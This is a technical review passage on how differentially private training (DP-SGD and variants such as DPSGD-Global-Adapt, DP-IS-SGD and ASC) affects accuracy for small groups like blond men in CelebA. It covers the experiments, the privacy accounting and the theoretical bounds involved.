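Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping harms groups unequally mainly by changing the direction of the batch gradient. To illustrate this with the worked example, suppose that the 4,061 other gradients mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length 400, and that blond men's gradients all point at right angles to that sum. Before clipping, blond men's gradients have a sum of length 350, so the batch gradient lies 41 degrees from the other gradients' sum. After clipping, blond men's sum has length 35 and the angle is 5 degrees.

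A small step of fixed length reduces a group's loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and that group's gradient. The cosine falls from 0.66 to 0.09 for blond men, while it rises from 0.75 to nearly 1 for everyone else. A higher learning rate can make up for a gradient that is too short, but it does not correct the gradient's direction.

To compare the two kinds of error, Esipova and colleagues trained two digit classifiers without noise. The first, trained with steps in the original direction but of the clipped length, scored 93.5% on the rare 8s and 99.0% on the common 2s. The second, trained with steps in the clipped direction but of the original length, scored 84.1% on the 8s and 96.8% on the 2s.

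This supports their argument, but the second classifier took longer steps than clipping would allow, which may have exaggerated the harm from a wrong direction. The results are also hard to compare with standard training. In Esipova and colleagues' main experiment, the standard model scored 84.3% on the 8s, almost the same as the classifier with the wrong direction, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

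Their remedy is to scale all gradients by the same factor. If $Z$ is at least as large as the longest gradient, multiplying every gradient by $C/Z$ keeps them all within the limit without changing the direction of their sum. In the worked example, $Z=10$ would restore blond men's share of the summed lengths to 8%. But the majority's gradients would be a tenth as long, with the same amount of noise.

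An existing method, DPSGD-Global, scales gradients in this way but discards any longer than $Z$. Esipova and colleagues' version, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, clips those gradients instead, since they often come from underrepresented groups. It also adjusts $Z$ during training, using a noisy count of long gradients. Neither method needs group labels.

### A CelebA test with eyeglasses

Esipova and colleagues tested these methods on CelebA, with gender as the target and eyeglasses as the group attribute. They trained a small network with about 121,000 parameters at $\varepsilon=2.49$. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the privacy cost is the drop from standard training.

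| Method | Accuracy without glasses | Accuracy with glasses | Privacy cost without glasses | Privacy cost with glasses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 95.8% | 89.7% | – | – |
| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 74.0% | 9.3 points | 15.7 points |
| DPSGD-F | 91.8% | 79.7% | 4.0 points | 10.0 points |
| DPSGD-Global | 93.1% | 82.5% | 2.7 points | 7.2 points |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 94.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |

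DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 6.4 points more for people with glasses than for people without them. DPSGD-F made the model more accurate for both groups but, unlike in the digit experiment, left this gap almost unchanged at 6.0 points. DPSGD-Global-Adapt reduced the gap to 3.6 points and raised accuracy for people with glasses by 10.5 points over DP-SGD. Accuracy still fell more than three times as much for people with glasses as for people without them, although Esipova and colleagues write that global scaling "removes disparate impact".

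Some of the improvement may also come from the training settings. Esipova and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for DP-SGD and 0.1 for the two global methods, to compensate for those methods' shorter gradients. Their DP-SGD model had the same learning rate, clipping limit and noise multiplier as Xu and colleagues' digit model, which lost far less accuracy with a higher clipping limit. A better-tuned DP-SGD model might therefore have narrowed the difference on CelebA too.

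This test is easier than the one on blond men in one respect, because the group is larger. People with glasses appear in 6.5% of CelebA's images. Each group also contains both men and women. Men make up 79% of the people with glasses, so a model that treated glasses as evidence of being male could misclassify many women with glasses and still have fairly high accuracy on the group. Those women appear in only 1.3% of CelebA's images, and the test results do not include a separate accuracy for them.

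## Private training on the four groups, with and without reweighting

Kulynych and colleagues used DP-SGD to train networks to predict blond hair on the four groups. Private training lowered test accuracy on blond men from 42% to 29%. When they also drew images of blond men more often during private training, accuracy rose to 85%. Drawing them more often without privacy did not help. Their explanation is that private training stops a network from memorising individual images, so a group's training accuracy predicts its accuracy on new images fairly well.

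### Why training and test accuracy should agree

The argument goes from privacy to stability, and from stability to group accuracy. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $\tau$-stable if replacing one training image changes the probability of any set $S$ of models by at most $\tau$:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\;\le\;\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\tau .$$

Differential privacy lets one image multiply a probability by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, whereas stability limits the change to a fixed amount. Kulynych and colleagues prove that an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private procedure is always stable with

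$$\tau=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

and that no smaller value works for every private procedure.

The second step replaces one blond man's photograph in the training set with another's. The first photograph is now unseen, so the model's accuracy on it counts as test accuracy. By stability, the probability of classifying it correctly has changed by at most $\tau$. Averaged over blond men and over possible training sets, the group's training and test accuracies therefore differ by at most $\tau$. This bound holds for a group of any size, provided the training set contains at least one member. A cruder argument that treated blond men as a fraction of the whole dataset would give a bound 117 times as large.

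The bound is strong only for very small epsilons. It allows a gap of 5 points at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 46 points at $\varepsilon=1$, 76 points at $\varepsilon=2$ and 99.9 points at $\varepsilon=8$. These values assume that the two datasets differ by replacing one record, so an epsilon calculated for adding or removing a record has to be roughly doubled first. At the epsilons common in CelebA experiments, the bound allows almost any gap, so the theory suggests that training and test accuracy will be close but does not guarantee it.

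The bound also holds only on average over training sets. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial, useless procedure whose average gap is zero. Half of its models get every training image right, the other half get every one wrong, and all are right on about half of new images. Kulynych and colleagues also prove a stronger result, with a bound four times as large, that excludes such cases for accuracy on the whole dataset.

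In the experiments, the gap between training and test accuracy on CelebA's worst group shrank as epsilon fell. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) and shorter training also shrank it, so privacy is not the only way to narrow the gap.

### Accuracy on each group

Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, for 50 passes over the data, without weight decay or early stopping. Importance weighting counts the loss on images from small groups more heavily, and importance sampling draws those images more often. Each table cell gives training accuracy, then test accuracy.

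| Method | Blond women | Blond men | Non-blond women | Non-blond men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 100% / 80% | 99% / 42% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| Importance weighting | 98% / 87% | 99% / 49% | 98% / 95% | 99% / 98% |
| Importance sampling | 100% / 83% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 99% |
| DP-SGD | 80% / 74% | 41% / 29% | 96% / 98% | 99% / 100% |
| Private importance sampling | 94% / 92% | 96% / 85% | 88% / 91% | 90% / 92% |

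Replacing standard training with DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points for blond men and 6 for blond women. Accuracy rose by one point for non-blond women and stayed at about 100% for non-blond men. Average accuracy, weighted by the official test counts, is about 95% for both methods, so it does not show the losses for the blond groups.

The standard model's failure on blond men appears only in testing, where its accuracy falls to 42% from 99% in training. The DP-SGD model already fails in training, with 41% accuracy on the group. This also explains why importance sampling works here only with private training. Without privacy, a large network can fit every training image whatever its weight, and after that, drawing blond men more often corrects no further training errors. The DP-SGD model misclassifies more than half of the blond men it trains on, so drawing them more often does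 change the result.

With private importance sampling, accuracy on blond men is still 11 points lower in testing than in training. Worst-group accuracy drops only 3 points, from 88% to 85%, because the worst group changes from non-blond women in training to blond men in testing. Kulynych and colleagues use the worst-group gap to measure agreement between training and testing, and write that the worst group was the same in both in all their experiments. Their table contradicts this, and their measure understates the gap for blond men.

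The improvement comes with many more false positives. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the evidence threshold, calculated earlier with Bayes' rule, from 48 for men and 3.1 for women to 1 for everyone. The private importance-sampling model correctly labels about 153 of the 180 blond men in the test set but also labels about 600 other men blond. Only about one in five of the men it labels blond are blond, compared with at least two thirds for the standard model.

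### Private importance sampling and its cost

The algorithm, DP-IS-SGD, changes only the sampling step of DP-SGD. Let $\bar p$ be the sampling probability that DP-SGD would use for every image, $m$ the number of groups and $q_g$ the share of training images in group $g$. Each image in group $g$ enters a batch independently with probability

$$p_g=\frac{\bar p}{m\,q_g}.$$

This keeps the average batch size the same and draws equally from all groups. Clipping and noise work as before. The method needs a group label for every training image and assumes the group shares are known, although a developer could estimate them privately.

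For CelebA, Kulynych and colleagues set $\bar p=0.0001$, which gives an average batch of only 16 images.

| Group | Images per batch, DP-SGD | Images per batch, groups equalised | Change in sampling probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 7.2 | 4.1 | × 0.57 |
| Non-blond men | 6.7 | 4.1 | × 0.61 |
| Blond women | 2.3 | 4.1 | × 1.8 |
| Blond men | 0.14 | 4.1 | × 29 |

Under DP-SGD, a blond man appears about once in seven batches. Equalising the groups puts about four in every batch.

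A trained model can reveal more about an image the more often that image enters the batches. Differential privacy has to hold for every record, so the accounting must use the highest sampling probability for all of them. Kulynych and colleagues prove that DP-IS-SGD has the same guarantee as a DP-SGD run that samples every image at that highest rate. If the noise and the number of steps stay the same, the reported epsilon becomes about 29 times as large, by the rule of thumb that epsilon grows in proportion to the sampling rate. Adding more noise can offset this increase. On the Adult census data, where equalising four groups multiplies the highest rate by about seven, Kulynych and colleagues raised the noise multiplier from 1 to 5 to keep epsilon near 0.7.

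Actual protection varies between groups. An image of a non-blond woman enters batches 1/52 as often as an image of a blond man, so her privacy loss is far below the reported epsilon, while his is close to it. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that accounting for each person's privacy loss separately could tighten the analysis.

The earlier estimate of signal and noise shows where the benefit to blond men comes from. With the new sampling probabilities, the ratio for group $g$ becomes $n_g p_g\sqrt T/\sigma$, where $n_g$ is its number of training images. Epsilon is roughly proportional to $p^*\sqrt T/\sigma$, where $p^*$ is the highest sampling probability. The ratio is therefore proportional to

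$$n_g\,\frac{p_g}{p^*}\,\varepsilon .$$

For blond men $p_g=p^*$, so their signal-to-noise ratio is $n_g\varepsilon$, the same as under DP-SGD at the same epsilon. Importance sampling reduces every other group's ratio to this level, by a factor of 52 for non-blond women. On this rough estimate, blond men gain because the other groups no longer outweigh them, while the other groups learn from noisier gradients.

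### The trade-off at different epsilons

Kulynych and colleagues compared the two private methods on CelebA over a range of epsilons, with $\delta$ about three in a million. For $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 12, private importance sampling's average accuracy was about 8 points lower than DP-SGD's, and its largest accuracy gap between two groups was 40 to 60 points smaller. The 8-point loss is about 1,600 test images, or nine times the number of blond men in the test set. The loss is about 4 points for the models in the per-group table. The table does not include their epsilon, but it was probably larger, given the smaller loss.

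Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much an error on each group matters. If all errors count equally, DP-SGD is better. If the groups will be equally common in use, private importance sampling averages 90% accuracy and DP-SGD averages 75%, based on the per-group table.

On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and other organisms, the method narrowed the gap between groups but sharply reduced overall accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues attribute this to the smallest group, and the counts support that explanation. Protozoa have only 309 of the 550,000 training images, so equalising the 13 groups samples them 137 times as often as uniform sampling would. The privacy accounting then applies that rate to every image. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces grouped by gender and race, the largest group is only about seven times the size of the smallest, and reweighting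 made little difference to the gap.

The researchers could not get good accuracy on CelebA with DPSGD-F, which sets a separate clipping limit for each group, so they compared the two methods on Adult. The four groups in Adult combine gender with income above or below $50,000.

| Method | Epsilon | Largest gap between groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | – | 66 points | 83.6% |
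| DP-SGD | 0.66 | 85 points | 80.2% |
| DPSGD-F | 0.70 | 66 points | 83.2% |
| Private importance sampling | 0.71 | 25 points | 76.6% |

Privacy had widened the gap, and DPSGD-F brought it back to that of standard training. Importance sampling narrowed the gap further because it also counteracts the imbalance in the data. But its overall accuracy is barely above the 75.5% that a classifier would score by predicting a low income for everyone.

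### What tuning alone achieves

The comparison of 42% with 85% exaggerates the benefit of private training, because the non-private models in it were trained without weight decay or early stopping. In a separate experiment, Kulynych and colleagues used validation data to choose the regularisation strength and stopping point for each method.

| Method | Blond men, untuned | Worst group, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|
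| Standard training | 42% | 73.0% |
| Importance sampling | 38% | 82.4% |
| Importance weighting | 49% | 89.0% |
| Group DRO | – | 84.5% |
| Private importance sampling | 85% | 86.0% |

Tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 31 points for standard training and 40 for importance weighting, but by only one for private importance sampling (DP-IS-SGD). The private method gained little because clipping and noise had already limited memorisation, which is also what weight decay and early stopping do. Once tuned, ordinary importance weighting scored 3 points higher than DP-IS-SGD, so a developer who does not need privacy has little reason to use the private method for fairness. Adding gradient noise without clipping, which gives no privacy guarantee, also helped little, with importance weighting scoring 88.5% and importance sampling 84.9%.

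The two columns are not strictly comparable. The tuned scores are averages over three random splits of CelebA, which may put photos of the same celebrity in both the training and test sets, while the official split does not. That might help explain why 73.0% is so far above the 47.2% that Qiu and colleagues list for standard training with gender labels for model selection. Other reweighting results are also lower. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 84.3% for a method that gives the groups equal weight.

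The 86.0% also does not show accuracy under strong privacy, because Kulynych and colleagues used private training in this experiment to improve worst-group accuracy and did not require a privacy guarantee. They chose the noise multiplier from 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and give no epsilon. At a multiplier of 0.1, a single image's clipped gradient can be ten times as large as the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise does very little to hide that image's contribution.

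Tuning DP-SGD without reweighting is a less reliable remedy. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) searched over learning rates, batch sizes, clipping limits and other settings at $\varepsilon=5$. Tuning the private models directly often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness than reusing settings from standard training, but it did not reliably remove the accuracy gap. Their CelebA test used the same eyeglasses groups as Esipova and colleagues' test, so it does not show how much tuning would improve accuracy for blond men.

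### What theory says about private worst-group loss

DP-IS-SGD fixes each group's weight in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (Zhou and Bassily, 2024) studies how well any private algorithm can minimise the worst group's loss.

Let $w$ be the model's parameters and $d$ their number. There are $p$ groups, and $L_i(w)$ is the model's expected loss on a new example from group $i$. The quantity of interest is the excess worst-group risk, which is how much higher the model's worst-group loss is than the lowest achievable one:

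$$\mathcal{E}(w)=\max_i L_i(w)-\min_{w'}\max_i L_i(w').$$

With $K$ training examples in total, divided equally between the groups, their main algorithm has an expected excess risk of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac pK}+\frac{p\sqrt d}{K\varepsilon}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors, including the dependence on $\delta$, and constants for the range of allowed parameters, the size of the loss and how steeply it can change. With $n=K/p$ examples per group, the bound is easier to read as

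$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\right).$$

The first term comes from having limited data and would remain without privacy. Privacy adds the second term, which doubles if epsilon halves, if each group has half as many examples, or if the model has four times as many parameters.

In each round, the algorithm draws new examples from every group, finds parameters that nearly minimise the worst-group loss plus a penalty for moving far from the previous round's parameters, and adds Gaussian noise to the result. The penalty keeps any one example from changing the parameters much, so a limited amount of noise is enough for privacy. It also makes the procedure stable, which Zhou and Bassily use to show that each group's loss on new data stays close to its training loss. Their proof relies on the same link between stability and generalisation as the theory behind DP-IS-SGD,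 but they bound the loss itself as well as its change between training and testing.

They also show that no private algorithm can do substantially better when each group has a fixed dataset of the same size. If an algorithm can request new examples from whichever group it chooses, the best possible rate was still unknown in 2024. For that setting they give a second bound,

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon K}}+\sqrt{\frac{p}{K\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

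which can be lower than the first when there are many groups.

For CelebA, these results offer some guidance on privately retraining a last layer on fixed features, but almost none on the experiments above. Making the groups equal in size would mean cutting each to 1,387 images. At $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the privacy term in the main bound would then exceed the data term for models with more than about 1,387 parameters. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has about 2,000 parameters, which is close to this limit, but the whole network has more than 20 million. The theory also assumes a convex loss, which holds for training a last layer but not for training the whole network.

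### Adaptive methods tested in 2026

Zhou and Bassily ran no experiments. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) tested one of Zhou and Bassily's algorithms and proposed two others. They used the four CelebA groups but trained the classifier to predict gender instead of hair colour, so the scores are not comparable with those for hair colour. Blond men are presumably still the hardest group, because blond hair is associated with women.

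All the methods fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 at $\varepsilon=1$ for 50 passes over the data. The averages give each group equal weight.

| Method | How it favours a group with high loss | Worst group | Average of groups |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DP-SGD | It does not | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| DPSGD-F | Higher clipping limit | 8.8% | 50.9% |
| Loss reweighting | Multiplies the loss before clipping | 28.3% | 72.5% |
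| Zhou and Bassily's algorithm | Draws whole batches from one group | 4.6% | 51.2% |
| The same, with smaller batches for smaller groups | Draws whole batches from one group | 34.0% | 64.2% |
| ASC | Fills more of each batch from the group | 64.4% | 75.9% |

A classifier that labelled every face female would average 50%, so DPSGD-F and the original version of Zhou and Bassily's algorithm learned almost nothing. In tests on handwritten digits, DPSGD-F did much better above $\varepsilon=1$, so the strict epsilon may explain its poor result here.

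Zhou and Bassily's algorithm has a more severe version of DP-IS-SGD's accounting problem. At each step it picks one group at random, favouring groups with high loss, and draws the whole batch from that group. The privacy accounting must cover the worst case, in which every batch comes from the blond men. A batch of 256 is 18% of the 1,387 blond men but only 0.16% of the full training set. To reach $\varepsilon=1$, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 570, compared with about 5 for DP-SGD. Making each batch proportional to the size of its group avoids the extra noise, but a batch of blond men then contains only about two images.

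Loss reweighting fails for a different reason. Giving blond men a quarter of the total weight multiplies their gradients by 29, but clipping then shortens any gradient above the limit, which undoes most of the multiplication. This is a reason to prefer sampling in private training, even though weighting scored higher among the tuned non-private models.

The most accurate method, ASC (adaptively sampled and clipped worst-case group optimisation), proceeds as follows:

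1. Start with equal weights for the groups.
2. Fill each batch from all the groups in proportion to their weights.
3. Give each group its own clipping limit, lower for groups that the method samples at a higher rate, so that one step reveals equally little about a member of any group.
4. Add noise to the sum of all the clipped gradients and update the model.
5. After each pass over the data, measure every group's loss with added noise and raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses.

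With equal weights and a batch of 256, each group supplies 64 images. That is 4.6% of the blond men and 0.09% of the non-blond women, so ASC gives blond men a much lower clipping limit. This lets ASC avoid calculating everyone's privacy loss at the highest sampling rate, but it also shortens the gradients from a small group, which partly offsets the effect of sampling that group more often. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues acknowledge that privacy caps a group's influence roughly in proportion to its size, however often the method samples it, and that larger groups could overwhelm an extremely small one. They did not find this to be a problem in their tests.

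ASC's lead of 30 points in worst-group accuracy is far larger than the variation over five training runs. The scores also imply that ASC is less accurate on the other groups, averaging 79.7% compared with 84.8% for DP-SGD.

ASC's guarantee applies to datasets that differ only in one image, replaced by another from the same group, so it protects the rest of the photograph but does not hide which group it belongs to. On CelebA the group reveals both hair colour and gender, which someone might want to keep private. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues chose each method's settings non-privately, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and say that this would be unacceptable in a real application.

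They did not test DP-IS-SGD, and they describe Zhou and Bassily's paper as the only earlier work on the general problem. The two most promising private methods for the four groups have therefore not been compared directly, and their published scores use different targets, epsilons and definitions of privacy.

### Small groups also leak more

A large gap between training and test accuracy is a privacy risk. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain photograph was in the training set can guess "yes" whenever the model classifies it correctly. With the standard model in the per-group table, this method would correctly identify 99% of the blond men in the training set and wrongly flag 42% of those outside it. For non-blond women the figures are 100% and 97%, so the method is nearly useless. DP-SGD reduces the gap between the two rates for blond men from 57 percentage points to 12.

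Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, measured this with a stronger attack, LiRA. It trains many models with a given image and many without it, then checks which set the target model's confidence on that image resembles more. Set to wrongly flag one in every 1,000 images outside the training set, the attack identified 4.6% of the training images in the most exposed small group for non-private CelebA models, compared with 0.3% in a large group. Group DRO and retraining the last layer on balanced data both left these figures almost unchanged. These methods make a model more accurate on new images from a small group, but the model still memorises the group's training images.

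Zhang and colleagues also trained private models without reweighting, using a pre-trained network, batches of 1,024 and $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 128. Worst-group accuracy was lowest at $\varepsilon=1$ and rose as they loosened the privacy guarantee. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduced the attack's success on the most exposed group but hardly changed its average success. The attack's comparison models were trained without privacy, which may have made it less effective against private models. Their $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ is also above the usual limit of about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. In these runs, the small group stood to gain the most protection from strict privacy but also lost accuracy because of it.

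## Thousands of small subpopulations

Blond men have 1,387 training images, but some subpopulations defined by combinations of CelebA's attributes have only one. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved that on certain distributions, any private learner with high overall accuracy must do badly on the rarest subpopulations, and they looked for the same effect in CelebA. But at the epsilons researchers normally use, their proof does not apply to a group as large as blond men.

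### A long-tailed distribution

In the theory, all the examples in a subpopulation share one correct label. A few subpopulations are common and a very large number are rare. If $R$ is the number of rare subpopulations and $p$ is their combined share of the population, a random example comes from subpopulation $x$ with probability

$$\Pi(x)=\begin{cases}1/k & \text{if } x \text{ is common,}\\ p/R & \text{if } x \text{ is rare.}\end{cases}$$

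There are $(1-p)k$ common subpopulations, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The number of rare subpopulations, $R$, grows in proportion to the number of training examples, $N$, with $R/N$ approaching a constant $c$. A rare subpopulation therefore has $p/c$ training examples on average, however large the dataset becomes. In the theorems on accurate learners, this average is at most one.

CelebA's subpopulations have a similar long-tailed size distribution when all 40 attributes define them. Sanyal and colleagues divided the training images this way and found that some subpopulations had many images, while many others had just one.

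The main theorem also assumes that knowing the labels of other subpopulations doesn't help predict the label of this one. That is unrealistic for faces, since what a classifier learns about blond hair from photographs of women also helps it recognise blond hair in men.

### Accuracy discrepancy

Sanyal and colleagues measure unfairness by the accuracy discrepancy, which is the error rate on all the rare subpopulations together minus the error rate on everyone:

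$$\Gamma=\mathrm{err}_{\text{rare}}-\mathrm{err}_{\text{all}}=(1-p)\,(\mathrm{err}_{\text{rare}}-\mathrm{err}_{\text{common}}).$$

In slides for the paper, Sanyal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether films are safe for children. Thrillers and superhero films each make up 40% of the films, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of each. Five rare genres make up 4% each, and their error rates range from 50% to 80%, with an average of 70%. The overall error rate is 18%, so the accuracy discrepancy is 52 points.

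### Why a private learner misclassifies rare subpopulations

The main theorem rests on a lemma about how often a subpopulation appears in the training set. Let $\rho$ be the highest probability that any label has before the learner sees the data, which is one half for two equally likely labels. If a subpopulation appears at most

$$s_0=\left\lfloor\min\!\left(\frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon},\ \ln\frac{1}{2\delta}\right)\right\rfloor$$

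times, any $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private learner misclassifies it with probability greater than $(1-\rho)/3$. For two equally likely labels, this minimum is one sixth.

With two labels and $\delta=0$, the argument runs as follows.

1. Take two training sets that are identical except for one subpopulation with $\ell$ examples. All of its examples have the label "man" in one set and "woman" in the other.
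2. The two sets differ in $\ell$ records. By group privacy, the probability of any prediction can differ between them by a factor of at most $e^{\ell\varepsilon}$.
3. Suppose that the learner is right more than two thirds of the time on both sets. It then answers "man" with probability above 2/3 on the "man" set. If $\ell\varepsilon\le\ln 2$, the factor is at most 2, so it also answers "man" with probability above 1/3 on the "woman" set.
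4. That contradicts the assumption that it is right more than two thirds of the time on the "woman" set. The learner must therefore have an error rate of at least one third on one of the sets, and an average of at least one sixth over both.

The assumption of independent labels matters here because the rest of the training set could otherwise reveal the right answer.

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, $(\ln 2)/\varepsilon$ is 6.9, so the lemma covers subpopulations with up to six training examples. At $\varepsilon=1$ it is 0.69, so the lemma covers only subpopulations absent from the training set, and a learner without privacy would have to guess their labels too.

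### The minimum error at practical epsilons

The lemma's cut-off makes the effect of privacy look more abrupt than it is. Using step 2 in both directions gives a minimum for any number of examples. Let $a$ be the learner's average probability of being right over the two training sets. Each correct answer on one set is a wrong answer on the other, so $a\le e^{\ell\varepsilon}(1-a)$, and the error rate is at least

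$$1-a\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+e^{\ell\varepsilon}}.$$

| Training examples in the subpopulation | Minimum error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | At $\varepsilon=1$ | At $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 35.4% | 0.25% | Practically 0 |
| 40 | 1.8% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1,387 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Private experiments on CelebA mostly use epsilons of 1 or more. For example, Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) used $\varepsilon=8$ in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*. At $\varepsilon=8$, the minimum error the argument establishes is almost zero, even for a subpopulation with a single training example. The minimum is even lower if epsilon is defined for adding or removing a record, because the lemma replaces a record, which takes one removal and one addition.

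For the lemma to cover 1,387 examples, epsilon would have to be below about 0.0005. Even then, at $\delta=10^{-6}$ the second term in $s_0$ is about 13, so the lemma as stated covers no subpopulation with more than 13 examples. A more detailed version in the paper's appendix is less restrictive about delta but needs an equally small epsilon.

Sanyal and colleagues also describe a simple private learner that can easily learn the label of a group this size. The learner flips each training label with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and then gives every subpopulation its most common label. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it flips 47.5% of the labels. The majority vote is then wrong 45% of the time for a subpopulation with five examples, but only about 3% of the time for one with 1,387.

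Privacy therefore does not force accuracy on blond men down to the 29% that Kulynych and colleagues measured for DP-SGD. Their reweighted private model reached 85%. Photographs of blond men could still include many unusual kinds that have little in common with other images. Privacy would then force errors on the rarest kinds, but even those errors would be negligible at $\varepsilon=8$.

### Accurate private learners

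The first theorem concerns private learners that never misclassify a subpopulation with more than one training example. For $\varepsilon<1.11$ and $\delta<0.01$, Sanyal and colleagues prove that there are long-tailed distributions on which such a learner has

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{all}}\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\Gamma\ge 0.5,$$

where $\alpha$ can be any value below 0.025. The overall error can be this low because the rare subpopulations make up only a small part of the population.

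Most of this 50-point gap comes from missing data, though. The proof sets $c=10$ and $p\le0.26$, so a rare subpopulation has at most 0.026 training examples on average, and at least 97% of rare subpopulations have none. The proof also requires that no label has more than a 10% chance of being correct for a rare subpopulation, so even a non-private learner would be wrong on at least 90% of the subpopulations it had never seen.

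The second theorem allows some errors on the more frequent subpopulations. Let $p_1$ be the highest error rate on any subpopulation that appears more than $s_0$ times, and let $r$ be the proportion of rare subpopulations that appear at most $s_0$ times. For a very large training set, the result amounts to

$$\Gamma\ \ge\ (1-p)\left(\frac{1-\rho}{3}\,r-p_1\right).$$

The lemma gives the first term in the brackets, and the assumption that the learner is accurate on frequent subpopulations limits the second. Stricter privacy raises $s_0$ and so tends to raise $r$. Having more rare subpopulations has the same effect, because each then has fewer training examples.

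The sharper minimum separates the effect of privacy from that of missing data. Suppose there are two equally likely labels and rare subpopulations have one training example on average, so about 37% of them have none. A learner without privacy could memorise the labels of the subpopulations that have examples and guess on the rest, which would make it wrong on 18% of rare examples. A private learner would be wrong on at least 48% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 31% at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=8$ the minimum falls to 18%, so privacy need not add noticeable harm.

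### Equality through poor accuracy

Very strict privacy can reduce the gap by making the learner inaccurate on the common subpopulations as well. A common subpopulation has about $N/k$ training examples. Once $(\ln 2)/\varepsilon$ exceeds this number and $\delta$ is small enough, the lemma applies to every subpopulation, and the bounds in the third theorem approach

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{all}}\ge\frac{1-\rho}{3}\quad\text{and}\quad\Gamma\le(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1-\rho}{3}\right).$$

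This requires a very small epsilon. With $k=10$ and a training set the size of CelebA's, a common subpopulation has about 16,000 examples, and epsilon would have to be about 0.00004.

With two equally likely labels and $p=0.2$, the theorem guarantees an overall error of at least 17% but allows an accuracy discrepancy of up to 67 points, so it does not prove that the groups become equal. They become equal only in the limit, where the model's predictions do not depend on its training data and are equally inaccurate for every group.

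The pattern is clearer in artificial data. Sanyal and colleagues built clusters of points, gave each cluster a random label and trained private classifiers on them. At the smallest epsilons, overall accuracy was about 60% and the accuracy discrepancy was small. The discrepancy grew as they relaxed privacy, because the classifier first improved on the common clusters. Once overall accuracy passed about 80%, the discrepancy shrank as they relaxed privacy further. They found the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on law school records.

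### The CelebA experiment

For CelebA, Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict gender. They divided the images into $2^{11}=2{,}048$ possible cells using 11 other attributes, which they call Set A: pointy nose, earrings, wavy hair, lipstick, heavy makeup, attractive, receding hairline, blurry, bangs, hat and eyeglasses. They pooled the images from cells with fewer than 40 test images, called this pool the minority, and compared the model's accuracy on it with overall accuracy at several values of epsilon.

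The accuracy discrepancy grew steadily as epsilon fell. Overall accuracy stayed high at every epsilon tested, so the phase in which strict privacy makes everyone's accuracy poor did not appear. The trend was the same for minimum subpopulation sizes between 5 and 100 test images, but the largest discrepancy was smaller when the minimum was higher, which suggests that the smallest subpopulations fared worst.

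The theory explains only part of this result. CelebA has about eight training images for every test image, so a cell just under the limit of 40 test images has roughly 320 training images. Even a cell with a single test image typically has about eight. With eight examples, the minimum error is 31% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but 0.03% at $\varepsilon=1$. The assumption of one label per subpopulation also fails, because gender is not among the 11 attributes, so a cell can contain both men and women.

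### Comparison with the four groups

The minority in this experiment is a very different kind of group from blond men.

| | Four groups | Cells from 11 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Blond hair | Gender |
| Attributes that define the groups | Hair colour and gender | 11 attributes other than gender |
| Correct answers within a group | All the same | Can differ |
| Number of groups | 4 | Up to 2,048 |
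| Group of interest | The one with the lowest accuracy | All cells with fewer than 40 test images, pooled |
| Score | Accuracy on that group | Overall accuracy minus accuracy on the pool |

Blond men have 180 test images, too many to enter the pool even at the highest limit of 100. The cell definition could also exclude them, because if hair colour were the target and gender the only other attribute, the cells would be men and women. Both are large, so blond men would count as part of the majority.

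The same can happen in the gender experiment. A man wearing lipstick and heavy makeup may belong to a common cell that consists almost entirely of women. If the classifier labels him a woman, the error lowers the accuracy measured for the majority, although it is the kind of failure the four-group test is meant to detect.

### What pooling hides

Pooling fine subdivisions avoids the problem of having too few images in each, because one error in a pool of 1,000 images changes accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

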